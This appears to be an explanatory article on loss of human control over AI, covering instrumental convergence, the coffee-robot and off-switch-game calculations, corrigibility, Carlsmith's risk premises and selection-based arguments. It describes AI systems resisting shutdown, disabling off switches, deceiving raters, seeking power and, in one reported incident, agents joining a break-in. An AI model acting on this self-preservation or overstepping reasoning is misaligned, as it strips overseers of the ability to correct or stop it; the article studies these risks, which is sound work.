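# Loss of human control over advanced technology, and whether AI systems could come to optimise for their own persistence

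## What loss of human control means and how the worry arose

Loss of human control over artificial intelligence (AI) means that people can no longer correct, stop or redirect an AI system, or AI development as a whole. The English writer Samuel Butler raised the same worry about steam-age machinery in 1863. By September 2026, Paul Christiano, a researcher who works on making AI systems act as people intend, saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", as Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. Much of the disagreement is about the narrower question of whether AI systems could come to optimise for their own persistence, and what would make them do so.

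Loss of control has no settled definition. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report for the research institute RAND, uses the term for situations in which human oversight does not adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, and unintended, possibly catastrophic consequences follow. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* applies it when a system has departed so far from its authorised limits that the operator can no longer prevent, contain or reverse the unwanted outcomes. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, an American bill of September 2025, has a much broader definition. According to the Institute's summary, a "loss-of-control scenario" under the bill requires only that a system act against instructions or outside its intended scope.

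These differences matter when classifying a real case. In 2026, during a capability test at OpenAI, about 700 of roughly 1,200 AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models; Lo and Zhao (2026) cite the episode in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*. The break-in easily fits the bill's definition, since the agents went well outside their intended scope. It arguably fits RAND's too, but it fits the Institute's much less well, because OpenAI could apparently still contain the agents once it found out what they were doing.

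Warning signs are therefore different from loss of control itself. Somani and colleagues name deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication as signs that researchers have already seen in advanced models, but add that there is no consensus on which capabilities could lead to a loss of control. The Institute for Security and Technology lists seven indicators and finds examples of every one, yet concedes that there is so far no hard evidence of AI's potential for loss of control. Only the top level on its warning scale, level 5, describes a breakdown of the control mechanisms in which corrective measures no longer work.

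Loss of control could be sudden or gradual. It would be sudden if a system gained abilities or resources faster than people noticed. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if a system has taken control of significant resources before anyone detects the risk. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks a gradual loss is more likely, with AI models slowly gaining influence over decisions and over social and economic life.

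Humans could lose control of a system because it resists them or because they give control up. A system that resists might hide what it is doing, copy itself elsewhere or disable its shutdown mechanism. Where people give control up, the off switch may still work but go unused because a bank or an army can no longer function without the system. David Krueger, who heads a nonprofit concerned with AI's risks to society, was describing this second process when he told the Los Angeles Times, in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), that "we are handing over more and more power to it". Either process can be fast or slow. A government could entrust its air defences to an automated system in one night of crisis, and a system could evade correction in small steps over years. An experiment on whether a model evades shutdown cannot show whether people will hand over power to a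 model that never resists.

### Goals, optimisation and selection

The debate borrows some of its vocabulary from the study of goal-directed agents and some from biology.

An optimising system either searches for whatever scores highest on some measure or has been shaped by training to score highly on it. A chess program searches by comparing possible moves and playing the one with the highest estimated value. Developers shape a chatbot by scoring its answers and adjusting the model so that high-scoring kinds of answer become more frequent. A model trained this way does not necessarily pursue the score. It may have acquired another aim that coincided with high scores during training but produces unwanted behaviour in new situations. The Institute for Security and Technology includes this failure among its indicators as "goal misgeneralization".

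A final goal is one a system pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is one it pursues because it helps achieve another goal. If a coding agent has the final goal of making a program pass its tests, getting more computing time may be an instrumental goal. Instrumental convergence is the claim that very different final goals lead to the same instrumental goals, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. Self-preserving behaviour means any action that keeps a system running, copies it or prevents changes to it, whatever the cause, so the term does not imply a wish to survive. Examples include an agent that blocks a shutdown command because the shutdown would interrupt its task, and a computer worm that copies itself because its author programmed it to.

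Natural selection is the change in a population that follows when three conditions hold:

1. Variation, meaning that the members differ. Developers who retrain one model on different data get versions that answer the same question differently.
2. Heredity, meaning that copies resemble their originals. A small model picks up many of a larger one's habits when developers train it on the larger one's answers.
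3. Differences in copying that the traits themselves cause. Users choose a flattering chatbot more often because it flatters them, and its maker then runs more copies of it.

The last condition includes a causal requirement that is easy to overlook. If a model spreads only because its maker has a bigger advertising budget, its traits did not cause the extra copies and are not being selected for. In biology, a variant's fitness is the rate at which it multiplies relative to its rivals.

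Lo and Zhao think that AI increasingly meets the three conditions. Later models inherit weights or training data from earlier ones, forming lineages. These lineages multiply when companies deploy the models or train new ones on their outputs. They vary through training, and they compete for computing power, capital and attention. No system needs to intend to reproduce. But the three conditions don't determine the direction of change. Farm dogs also meet them, for example, and breeders steer the change by choosing which dogs have pups.

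### From Butler to artificial life

In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter that the *Press* of Christchurch, New Zealand, printed on 13 June 1863, Butler applied the new theory of evolution to machinery. He called the lever, the wedge and the pulley the "earliest primordial types of mechanical life" and asked what creature would succeed humans in supremacy over the earth. He answered that machines would, and called for "war to the death" against them. Yet he also supposed, in a line that Lo and Zhao set at the head of their paper, that the machines "will treat us kindly", since they will depend on humans as humans depend on the lower animals. That line doesn't fit the reading of Pessimists Archive, a newsletter that reprints the letter in *A Warning About AI from 1863 (!)* and takes Butler to have predicted hostile creatures. The machines' supremacy alarmed him whether or not they were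 cruel. By the definition above, people in the position of a well-kept horse would have lost control even if nobody came to harm, because they would have no say in how they were kept.

The letter grew into part of Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon*. *A First Year in Canterbury Settlement With Other Early Essays*, a collection of his early writings, cites an editor's note on the connection. In his 1951 lecture *Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory*, Alan Turing expected that thinking machines, once they existed, would soon surpass human abilities and at some stage take control in the way *Erewhon* describes.

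Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in animals and machines), shifted the concern from machines succeeding humans to the purposes people give machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he argued that a machine may act too fast for people to intervene, so they should make sure beforehand that the purpose they give it is the one they really want. The machine in his argument has no ambitions of its own and carries out a badly chosen instruction before anyone can stop it.

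I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing during the war, added a feedback loop in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He argued that a machine that surpassed people in every intellectual activity could also design better machines, so the first one would be the last invention people ever needed to make. Good made the benefits conditional on the machine remaining sufficiently controllable, and whether it would is now in dispute. Popular retellings tend to omit this condition, but a note in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) includes it.

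In 1991, Doyne Farmer and Alletta Belin took up evolution again, writing about artificial life, the attempt to build lifelike processes in software and other media. According to Lo and Zhao, they described early artificial life-forms as dependent on humans to reproduce and evolve, much as Butler had described machines. Unlike Butler, they treated this dependence as temporary. Self-modifying, autonomous systems could follow and evolve beyond human control, so they urged people to shape that evolution early. If they were right, Butler's reason for expecting kindness from machines holds only as long as machines need people to maintain and copy them.

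### Four views

Current arguments developed from these, and most of the debate centres on four views. Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom argued that a capable system with almost any final goal will tend to protect itself, even if nobody has built in a survival instinct, because it cannot achieve the goal once people have switched it off.

Dan Hendrycks and others base their argument on selection, which doesn't require a system to plan. If AI systems vary and inherit traits, the systems whose traits lead to more copies become common, whether or not anyone wanted those traits.

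Other writers focus on why people might hand control to AI, in a tradition that goes back to Jacques Ellul's and Langdon Winner's work on technology. They argue that companies and states that delegate decisions to AI gain an advantage over those that don't, so each has a reason to give up control even if all would prefer to keep it.

The opposing view is that people direct AI as engineers and breeders. They design the systems, decide which ones to copy and discard the rest, so on this view the systems will come to have the traits people want.

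### How researchers divide

The research group AI Impacts has run a series of large opinion surveys, polling AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. It collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. The Hungarian business site Portfolio described the results in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The group wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake.

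In the general question, respondents estimate the probability that future advances in AI will lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reprints this English wording from the 2023 round. The median answer in December 2024 was 10% and the mean 18.3%, up from 5% and 16.2% in 2023. The median doubled while the mean hardly moved, probably more because respondents favour round numbers than because their confidence collapsed. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, puts the lower quartile at 1% and the upper at 25%, and concludes that the field cannot agree on anything.

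These figures do not measure fear of losing control alone, because the question combines extinction with disempowerment and leaves the cause open. A respondent who fears that people will use AI to make a plague can give the same number as one who fears a system nobody can stop. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* attacked the framing of the 2023 round. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats framing effects, along with selection effects in who takes part, as a known weakness of expert surveys generally. Wording made a large difference in the latest round. Respondents gave 2042 as the year by which there is a 50% chance that machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 when asked about every occupation being open to automation. Portfolio also notes that researchers at the leading AI companies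 are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in the venues from which AI Impacts drew its sample.

Researchers can give loss of control a sizeable probability and still worry more about other dangers. In the same survey, 83% had substantial or extreme concern about the spread of false information, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals. A much smaller poll of 103 AI researchers, conducted by the news site Cybernews in October 2026, showed a similar pattern. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that over four in ten gave an AI catastrophe this century at least a 10% chance, while the largest group, 37.9%, saw malicious use by people as the main danger of the next ten years.

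Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, investigated the reasons for such numbers. He emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and 111 responded. About two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers, most of whom he had reached through a safety fellowship. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and their answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a "controllable tool" tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that anyone can turn them off if they misbehave, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. People who saw an "uncontrollable agent" expected drives towards self-preservation and control to emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced systems. The clusters are patterns of correlation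 between answers, so there is no headcount for either group. On individual statements, 51% agreed that such drives will emerge, 37% that AIs will remain tools without goals, and 35% that people can always turn them off.

Only 21% of the respondents knew the term instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it. (The paper's abstract gives 21% as the share who "had heard of" it, which is less precise than the data.) Those who knew the term were less likely to see AIs as tools without goals, 29% against 41%. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the safety literature than from disagreement with it. The causation could equally run the other way, since people who already worry have more reason to read that literature. Field's own experiment gives little support to his explanation. Respondents read a short text,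 in most cases a warning about advanced technology, and their opinions barely changed.

In this sample, the professions disagreed far more about whether people can always turn off a misbehaving AI than about whether self-preservation drives will emerge. On the off switch, safety researchers averaged 1.29, academics 2.93 and people in industry 2.71. On self-preservation drives, the averages were 3.71, 3.35 and 3.36. The sample included at most ten or so safety researchers, so the exact size of the gap is not very reliable.

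## The view that a capable goal-seeking system will protect itself

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless designers explicitly counteract them. His standard example is a robot whose only goal is to win games of chess. It cannot win games once unplugged, so it has a reason to stop people from unplugging it. It also has a reason to acquire computing power, which would improve its play, and to resist an owner who wants it to play draughts as well, which would leave less time for chess. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, extended this reasoning to a case where the robot kills a roboticist who keeps trying to unplug it, because its chess goal gives it no reason to avoid murder.

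Omohundro includes every design because he thinks systems that can improve themselves should converge on one way of making decisions. His *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a lecture transcript, illustrates this with a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis. The traveller would drive in circles, burning fuel without ending up better off. A system that can inspect and rewrite itself has an incentive to remove such flaws. It would eventually maximise expected utility, which means choosing the action with the highest total when the value of each possible outcome is multiplied by its probability and the results are added up.

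Bostrom's version of the argument, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), rests on two theses and does not require an agent to have fully consistent beliefs. He points out that inconsistent beliefs do an agent little harm unless someone exploits them, so there is no strong general reason to remove them all.

The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. A machine could excel at all of these and have counting the grains of sand on Boracay as its only final goal. The thesis could hold even if there are moral facts that would motivate anyone who fully understood them, because a system might plan superbly and still lack that understanding. The thesis concerns only which goals are possible, not which are likely, although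 Bostrom also argues that a goal like counting sand would be easier to build in than human values.

Bostrom's second thesis is instrumental convergence. Besides staying in operation and gaining resources, he lists three more things that help with a wide range of final goals: keeping those goals unchanged, thinking better and having better technology. He dislikes Omohundro's word "drives" because it suggests an urge. His example is that most people have good reasons to file a tax return but no drive to do it. He also thinks that keeping the goal is in a sense more basic than survival, because a program that can copy itself exactly has little reason to protect any one machine as long as some copy keeps pursuing the same goal.

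### The premises

The argument has five steps. Some are about reasoning and hold for anything that pursues a goal, while others are about how engineers build a system and could be false of a particular machine.

1. The system has a final goal that extends into the future, and it chooses plans by how well they serve that goal. (How systems are built.)
2. If people switch the system off or change its goal, they make it less likely that the system achieves the goal. (Reasoning.)
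3. The system can foresee this and can prevent it at an acceptable cost. (How systems are built, and what access people give them.)
4. Nothing in the system's goal or in its way of searching for plans excludes or outweighs prevention. (How systems are built.)
5. A system that takes whichever plan serves its goal best will therefore prevent the switch-off. (Reasoning.)

The steps about reasoning are hard to dispute. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, allows exceptions for "perverse" goals such as turning oneself off, but considers them irrelevant to most real systems. The orthogonality thesis supports the fourth step because it counters the objection that intelligence alone would eventually give a system scruples.

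The steps about construction are more vulnerable. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post, objects that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the space of moves it searches. This is true of an ordinary chess program, which has no representation of a plug or of the person reaching for it. The objection doesn't apply to a system that plans in the wider world, such as an agent that manages servers and represents the possibility that they will go down. Omohundro's argument requires his robot to be of this kind, and his example is a little misleading because most chess machines are not.

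Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, treats instrumental convergence as an empirical claim in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He imagines a system that runs an electricity grid and plans cleverly to send all the power to one town, against its owners' wishes, but never considers plans that involve gaining power over people. Training might produce such systems, since developers will presumably penalise any attempt to gain power that they notice. But the system would have to understand that more control would help it and consistently ignore this when planning. Carlsmith suspects that training for this would be delicate.

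He finds a rudimentary example of the opposite in an OpenAI experiment in which two teams of AIs played hide and seek in a simulated room with movable blocks and ramps. OpenAI rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them. Both teams still learned to take control of the objects, and the hiders locked the ramps away before the seekers could reach them. The experiment shows that a learning system can come to seek useful resources even when nobody rewards it for having them. It shows much less about planning, because it is unclear how much these AIs planned, if they did. The experimenters were also not trying to discourage the behaviour.

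Critics also point out that most people seem to want a comfortable life more than power. Carlsmith answers that power is hard for most people to get. Few would devote their lives to starting a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. Another objection is that humans seek power because doing so helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, whereas AI systems have no such history. Carlsmith notes that this alone doesn't answer the argument, which rests on the usefulness of power and not on a comparison with humans. He takes the objection more seriously as a point about training, because AI developers can try to produce systems that don't seek power, whereas nothing directed evolution towards that result.

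### The coffee robot

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave a simple version of the argument using a robot whose only task is to fetch coffee. In Scientific American, he described the robot's self-preservation as "a logical consequence" of the fact that it cannot fetch coffee if it is dead.

Suppose a robot is delivering coffee, and it assigns a utility of 1 to a delivered coffee and 0 to anything else. There is a 0.2 probability that someone will switch it off on the way. It can disable the switch, but the time and effort would reduce its utility by 0.01. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected utility is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. If it disables the switch, it is certain to deliver the coffee, and its utility is 1 − 0.01 = 0.99. A robot that maximises expected utility therefore disables the switch, even though it has no fear of death and no dislike of the person who might press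 it.

In this example, the robot does better by disabling the switch whenever the reward it gives up to do so is smaller than the probability of a switch-off. If that probability were 0.005, the robot would expect a reward of 0.995 from leaving the switch alone and would do so. In a debate with Yann LeCun and others, quoted in *Fetch The Coffee!*, Russell made the stronger claim that the robot will necessarily disable the human if there is any chance of a switch-off, "however small". He called this a simple mathematical observation. That is true if disabling the human doesn't reduce the robot's reward. If disabling the human does reduce the reward, people have some room to keep a system compliant by making interference difficult and unnecessary shutdowns rare.

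The robot has more reason to disable its off switch when its goal extends further into the future. If it has a hundred coffees to fetch and being switched off today would prevent them all, it loses 20 coffees on average by leaving the switch alone and still loses 0.01 by disabling it. Bostrom's version of the argument therefore starts with an agent whose goal "extends some way into the future". A system has much less reason to protect itself if its task is short and has a definite end than if the task is open-ended.

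A designer could also add a penalty to the goal for disabling the switch. With a penalty of 0.5, the robot's expected value from disabling the switch would be only 0.5, so it would leave the switch alone. Russell's example therefore proves that one simple goal leads to self-protection. The theorems on power-seeking address whether most goals do.

### Survival as a means and as an end

Bostrom notes that humans often seem to value survival for itself, whereas the coffee robot stays on in order to fetch coffee. Persistence could become a final goal for an AI system too, because training can leave a model with an aim that merely coincided with high scores. If the robots that kept themselves running also delivered the most coffee, training might instil a tendency to keep running alongside the aim of fetching coffee, or even in place of it. Carlsmith mentions that a system might similarly value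 power intrinsically because power correlated with good performance in training, but he sets this possibility aside and relies only on power's usefulness for achieving other goals.

Once the coffee is on the table, a robot that values only the coffee has nothing left to gain, so disabling the switch would just lose it 0.01. A robot that values its own continuation would still disable the switch. If the owner offered to replace the robot with a faster model that does the same job, the robot that values only the coffee would have a reason to accept, and the other would have a reason to refuse. A system that resists shutdown in the middle of a task could be of either kind, so shutdown experiments need to test more than whether a system resists.

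Even an agent with a limited final goal can keep gathering resources. Bostrom considers an agent that has to make 32 paperclips and maximises the probability of having done so. After making them, it can count them again, check them against the specification and then check its checks. Each test adds less certainty than the last, but if testing carries no penalty and the agent has nothing else it prefers to do, it will go on testing and gathering resources for more tests. To avoid this, designers would have to build in a point at which the system treats the goal as met, or a penalty for continuing.

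### From self-protection to loss of control

A robot that protects its off switch has not yet taken control of anything. Carlsmith lists six premises about what else would have to happen by 2070 and estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones are true. The last column shows the running product of these probabilities.

| Premise | Carlsmith's probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
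| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, make plans and understand how power works | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but which still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
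| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's fifth premise describes the most extreme loss of control, and almost all of his doubt concerns the first five premises. He gives the third premise 40% because he is uncertain how hard it will be to train systems that avoid unwanted power-seeking in the situations they will actually face. He expects ordinary testing to reveal many problems before deployment, unless the systems actively hide them. He also expects smaller accidents to serve as warnings, which is one reason he puts the fourth premise no higher than 65%. He weighs this against the large number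 of developers, some less careful than others, and the pressure on more careful developers to keep up.

Carlsmith first put the overall risk at about 5%, then raised his estimate to more than 10% in May 2022. He does not regard either number as precise. Using low and high values for the premises, he got results between about 1% and 40%, and he admits that his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. Multiplying the probabilities of many premises can make an estimate too low, because people hesitate to call any single premise nearly certain. A catastrophe could also occur without all six premises being true. However, Carlsmith notes that most of the people he discusses these questions with are worried about AI, which may have raised his estimate.

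The table is more useful for showing where people disagree. Someone who takes the first two premises as certain and keeps Carlsmith's other numbers gets about 10%. Someone who accepts those two premises but thinks safe systems will be about as easy to build as dangerous ones rejects the third, and this argument then gives them no reason to expect a catastrophe.

In *If anyone builds it, everyone dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are far more confident than Carlsmith. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, and Soares is its president. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they hold that losing control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI, and they expect such a system to win any conflict as easily as today's chess programs beat the best human players.

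A review in Lawfare calls their thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard it is to align an AI, whether a misaligned one would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. Carlsmith's probabilities fall well short of certainty on similar questions. The argument that a system will protect itself as a means to its goal does not settle any of them. It explains why a system with a bad goal would resist correction, but not how often developers will build such systems or whether the resistance will succeed.

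### Corrigibility

A designer might try to make the coffee robot accept the switch by rewarding it for shutting down on command. If the reward is c, leaving the switch alone yields 0.8 + 0.2c, which is more than 0.99 if c is above 0.95. But if c is well above 1, the shutdown is worth more than the coffee, and the robot has a reason to get someone to press the switch, perhaps by doing something alarming. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) proved in a simple three-step model that a system can gain by preventing a shutdown if the reward is too small, or by causing one if it is too large. A reward equal to what the system could have gained by carrying on, here 1, removes both incentives by making it indifferent to whether it is shut down.

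Soares and colleagues call a system corrigible if it tolerates or assists its makers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not deceive or manipulate them, repairs its safety measures or at least reports when they break, and builds only successors that are also corrigible. Indifference isn't enough to meet this standard, because an indifferent robot has no reason to spend even a minute mending a broken switch. Soares and colleagues also distrust penalties for deception, because a system with a reason to deceive would then search for ways of misleading people that the penalty's definition does not cover. They would rather have a system that never runs such a search. None of the proposals they examined met all their conditions, and in 2015 they described the problem as "wide-open".

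In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein (2024) builds on the idea of a high reward for shutdown and proposes systems whose final goal is to be shut down. If such a system escaped control and reached its off-button, it would shut itself down. Soares and colleagues had already raised the main objection, that such a system has an incentive to manipulate people into shutting it down. Goldstein considers this problem less serious than it looks, but it is hard to avoid altogether. The owners must keep the button out of reach until the system has done its work, and during that time it has a reason to provoke them into shutting it down.

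### The off-switch game

The main design response is to build a machine that is uncertain how much its goal is worth. Russell's lecture slides give three principles for this: the robot's goal is to satisfy human preferences, the robot is uncertain what these are, and human behaviour provides evidence about them. If someone reaches for the off switch, the robot infers that it was probably about to do something bad.

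*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this with one human and one robot. The robot moves first. It can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or propose the act and wait for the human to allow it or press the off switch. Both players receive the same payoff, which is the value of the act to the human if it goes ahead and 0 if it does not. Only the human knows this value.

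Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.6 to an act having a value of +1 and 0.4 to its having a value of −1. Acting at once yields 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average, and switching itself off yields 0. If the robot waits for a human who always judges correctly, the act goes ahead only if it is good, so waiting yields 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6 on average. The robot therefore does best by leaving the switch in working order. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that, with a perfectly rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives and is strictly better if the robot is uncertain whether the act is good or bad. The same reasoning underlies the theorem that free information never makes a rational decision-maker worse off.

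Real people make mistakes. If the human decides wrongly at a rate e, the robot gets 0.6 × (1 − e) from good acts and loses 0.4 × e on bad ones, which comes to 0.6 − e. This beats 0.2 only while e is below 0.4. If the human decided by tossing a coin, the value would fall to 0.1, and the robot would do better to ignore the switch.

The limit on human error becomes much tighter as the robot grows more confident. If the robot gives the good outcome a probability p and the human errs with probability e, acting at once yields 2p − 1 and waiting yields p − e. Waiting is therefore better only if e is below 1 − p, meaning the human is wrong less often than the robot expects to be. At p = 0.95 the human must err in less than 5% of cases, and at p = 0.99 in less than 1%. A system that rightly considers itself a better judge than its owners would have no reason to defer to them, even though it wants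 only what is good for them.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off switch. In their model, the human errs mostly when little is at stake, which is more realistic than a fixed error rate. The robot still has less reason to defer as the human becomes less reliable or the robot becomes more certain. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) criticised the original analysis for treating the human as an irrational player and for working out the robot's best action only under unrealistic assumptions about the robot's beliefs and the human's errors.

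Designers cannot solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot that is more uncertain than the evidence justifies produces less value for its user, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. A company would therefore have a commercial reason to make its systems more confident, which would also make them harder to correct.

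In the model, the human is also the robot's only source of information. If the robot could learn the act's value by itself, it could disable the switch, investigate and then decide. In the example above, a perfect investigation would give it the full 0.6, more than it would get by waiting for a human who sometimes makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this an important limitation, and it matters more for systems that can gather evidence on their own.

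The robot must also have the right idea of what it is uncertain about. Soares and colleagues had already raised this difficulty in 2015. They imagined programmers who tell a system to maximise people's inner satisfaction and expect to correct it by expressing dissatisfaction if it does anything alarming. The system is uncertain what satisfies people, so it investigates whether opiates or stimulants work better. It would still resist anyone who tried to stop the drugging by turning it off, because a shutdown would leave people less satisfied as it understands satisfaction.

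## The view that selection will favour AI systems that persist

The coffee robot disables its off switch because it foresees that it couldn't fetch the coffee if it were switched off. Selection can make self-preserving behaviour common without such foresight. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, imagines two AI systems, one easy to deactivate and the other built so deeply into its operators' daily work that deactivating it would be a nuisance. Operators are more likely to turn off the first. If developers then base new systems on those still in use, systems that are hard to turn off become more common, although no system planned this and nobody wanted it.

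The philosopher Maarten Boudry doubts that AI evolution is dangerous at present, but he takes selection more seriously than instrumental convergence. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), he calls selection a proven mechanism for producing selfish and aggressive creatures that works as well in software as in living tissue. He thinks instrumental convergence rests on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are linked.

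Software has already evolved in this way on a small scale. In Tierra, a digital world that Tom Ray created more than 30 years ago, small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processor time. Ray set no target for them. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, parasites appeared that skipped the resource-intensive copying steps and took what they needed from nearby hosts. Hosts then evolved resistance, and parasites of the parasites followed.

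Something like deception can also evolve. *Nothing in evolution makes sense except in the light of parasitism* describes a model in which mutations sometimes deleted the part of a program that did the copying. The remainder still resembled a working replicator, so it could get past the defences that other programs had evolved against parasites. Such a program has no beliefs about its neighbours and no wish to mislead them. But researchers had designed these worlds for tiny self-copying programs, so the results show what selection can produce but are weak evidence of how likely it is among commercial AI models.

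### How a small advantage spreads

If a variant makes up 0.1% of a population of AI agents and multiplies 2% faster than its rivals in each generation, it will reach half the population after about 349 generations. It starts with 999 rivals for every copy, and the ratio of copies to rivals grows by a factor of 1.02 each generation, so the two are equal when 1.02ᵗ = 999. People could easily overlook the variant at first, since it needs about 117 generations to reach 1%.

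If people find and remove 3% of the variant's copies in each generation, its relative fitness falls to 1.02 × 0.97, or about 0.989, and the variant dies out. The table gives the outcome for other rates of removal.

| Share of the variant's copies that people remove each generation | Relative fitness | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.02 | Half the population after about 349 generations |
| 1% | 1.0098 | Half the population after about 708 generations |
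| 1.5% | 1.0047 | Half the population after about 1,473 generations |
| 2% | 0.9996 | Its share halves about every 1,700 generations |
| 3% | 0.9894 | Its share halves about every 65 generations |

To stop the variant from taking over, people have to remove slightly more copies than its advantage adds, which here means just under 2%. They must be able to recognise the variant, however. If they deleted 3% of all agents regardless of type, the variant would keep its 2% lead and take over as before. The direction of change therefore depends on who controls copying and what they can detect.

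The time this takes depends on how long a generation lasts. If a generation is a new model every four months, 349 generations take 116 years, and a 2% advantage hardly matters. If agents revise their instructions every day and the more successful instructions spread, 349 generations take less than a year. A variant that multiplies 50% faster than its rival needs only about 17 generations for the same change.

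Hendrycks relies on a more general result, the Price equation, which gives the change in a population's average for any trait:

change in average = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w × Δz) / w̄

Here z is an individual's value for the trait, w is the number of copies it leaves, w̄ is the average of w, and Δz is the difference in z between a copy and its original. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive if individuals with more of the trait tend to leave more copies. The average E(w × Δz) measures the effect of changes during copying, such as a developer retraining a model before releasing the next version. In the example, copies are exact, so only the covariance matters. The variant's share grows by 0.002 percentage points in the first generation and by about half a percentage point per generation once it makes up half the population.

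The equation doesn't refer to genes, and Hendrycks is right that it applies to AI. But it is true of every population by definition, including one that people breed for obedience, so he cannot use it to show which traits lead to more copies. He needs evidence about how people and companies choose AI systems.

### Hendrycks's case

Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, argues that AI development meets the conditions for selection even while people do all the copying. He expects many different AI agents instead of one dominant system, because companies, armies and private users will adapt models to their own purposes. Even developers who train a model from scratch pass traits on, because they reuse the architectures, datasets and training environments that worked before. Web browser designs have spread in a similar way, though browsers don't copy themselves. Users abandoned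 Internet Explorer, and Microsoft eventually based its replacement, Edge, on the same underlying technology as its rival Chrome.

*Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* takes the opposite view, that computers cannot evolve to succeed humans unless they learn to replicate themselves entirely without human intervention. This is a reasonable objection to the idea that AI already evolves like bacteria, but it doesn't show that selection is absent when people do the copying. Wheat, for example, is sown by farmers and has still spread across the world and changed a great deal.

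In Hendrycks's account, the selection pressure comes mainly from competition between companies and between states. Those that adopt the most effective agents beat those that don't, so these agents become common. He compares agents that may never break the law with agents that only have to avoid getting caught. The second kind has every option the first has, plus some others, so it does better whenever an undetected offence would help it.

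He expects deception to spread because users adopt AI that seems useful, whether or not it is. During training, human raters reward answers they believe to be true, so a model that knows more than they do can score better by agreeing with their mistakes. Power-seeking may spread because an agent with more resources and influence can do more for its owner, who then has a reason to keep it. An agent can also make itself hard to remove, perhaps by persuading its owner that an accessible off switch makes it less reliable.

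Hendrycks argues that competition has already eroded safety, citing the fact that successful AI has become harder to understand. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and large language models had abilities that their developers discovered only after release. This shows that developers will accept less transparency in return for better performance. It is weaker evidence that they will accept deception, because deception makes a product worse for the customer who discovers it.

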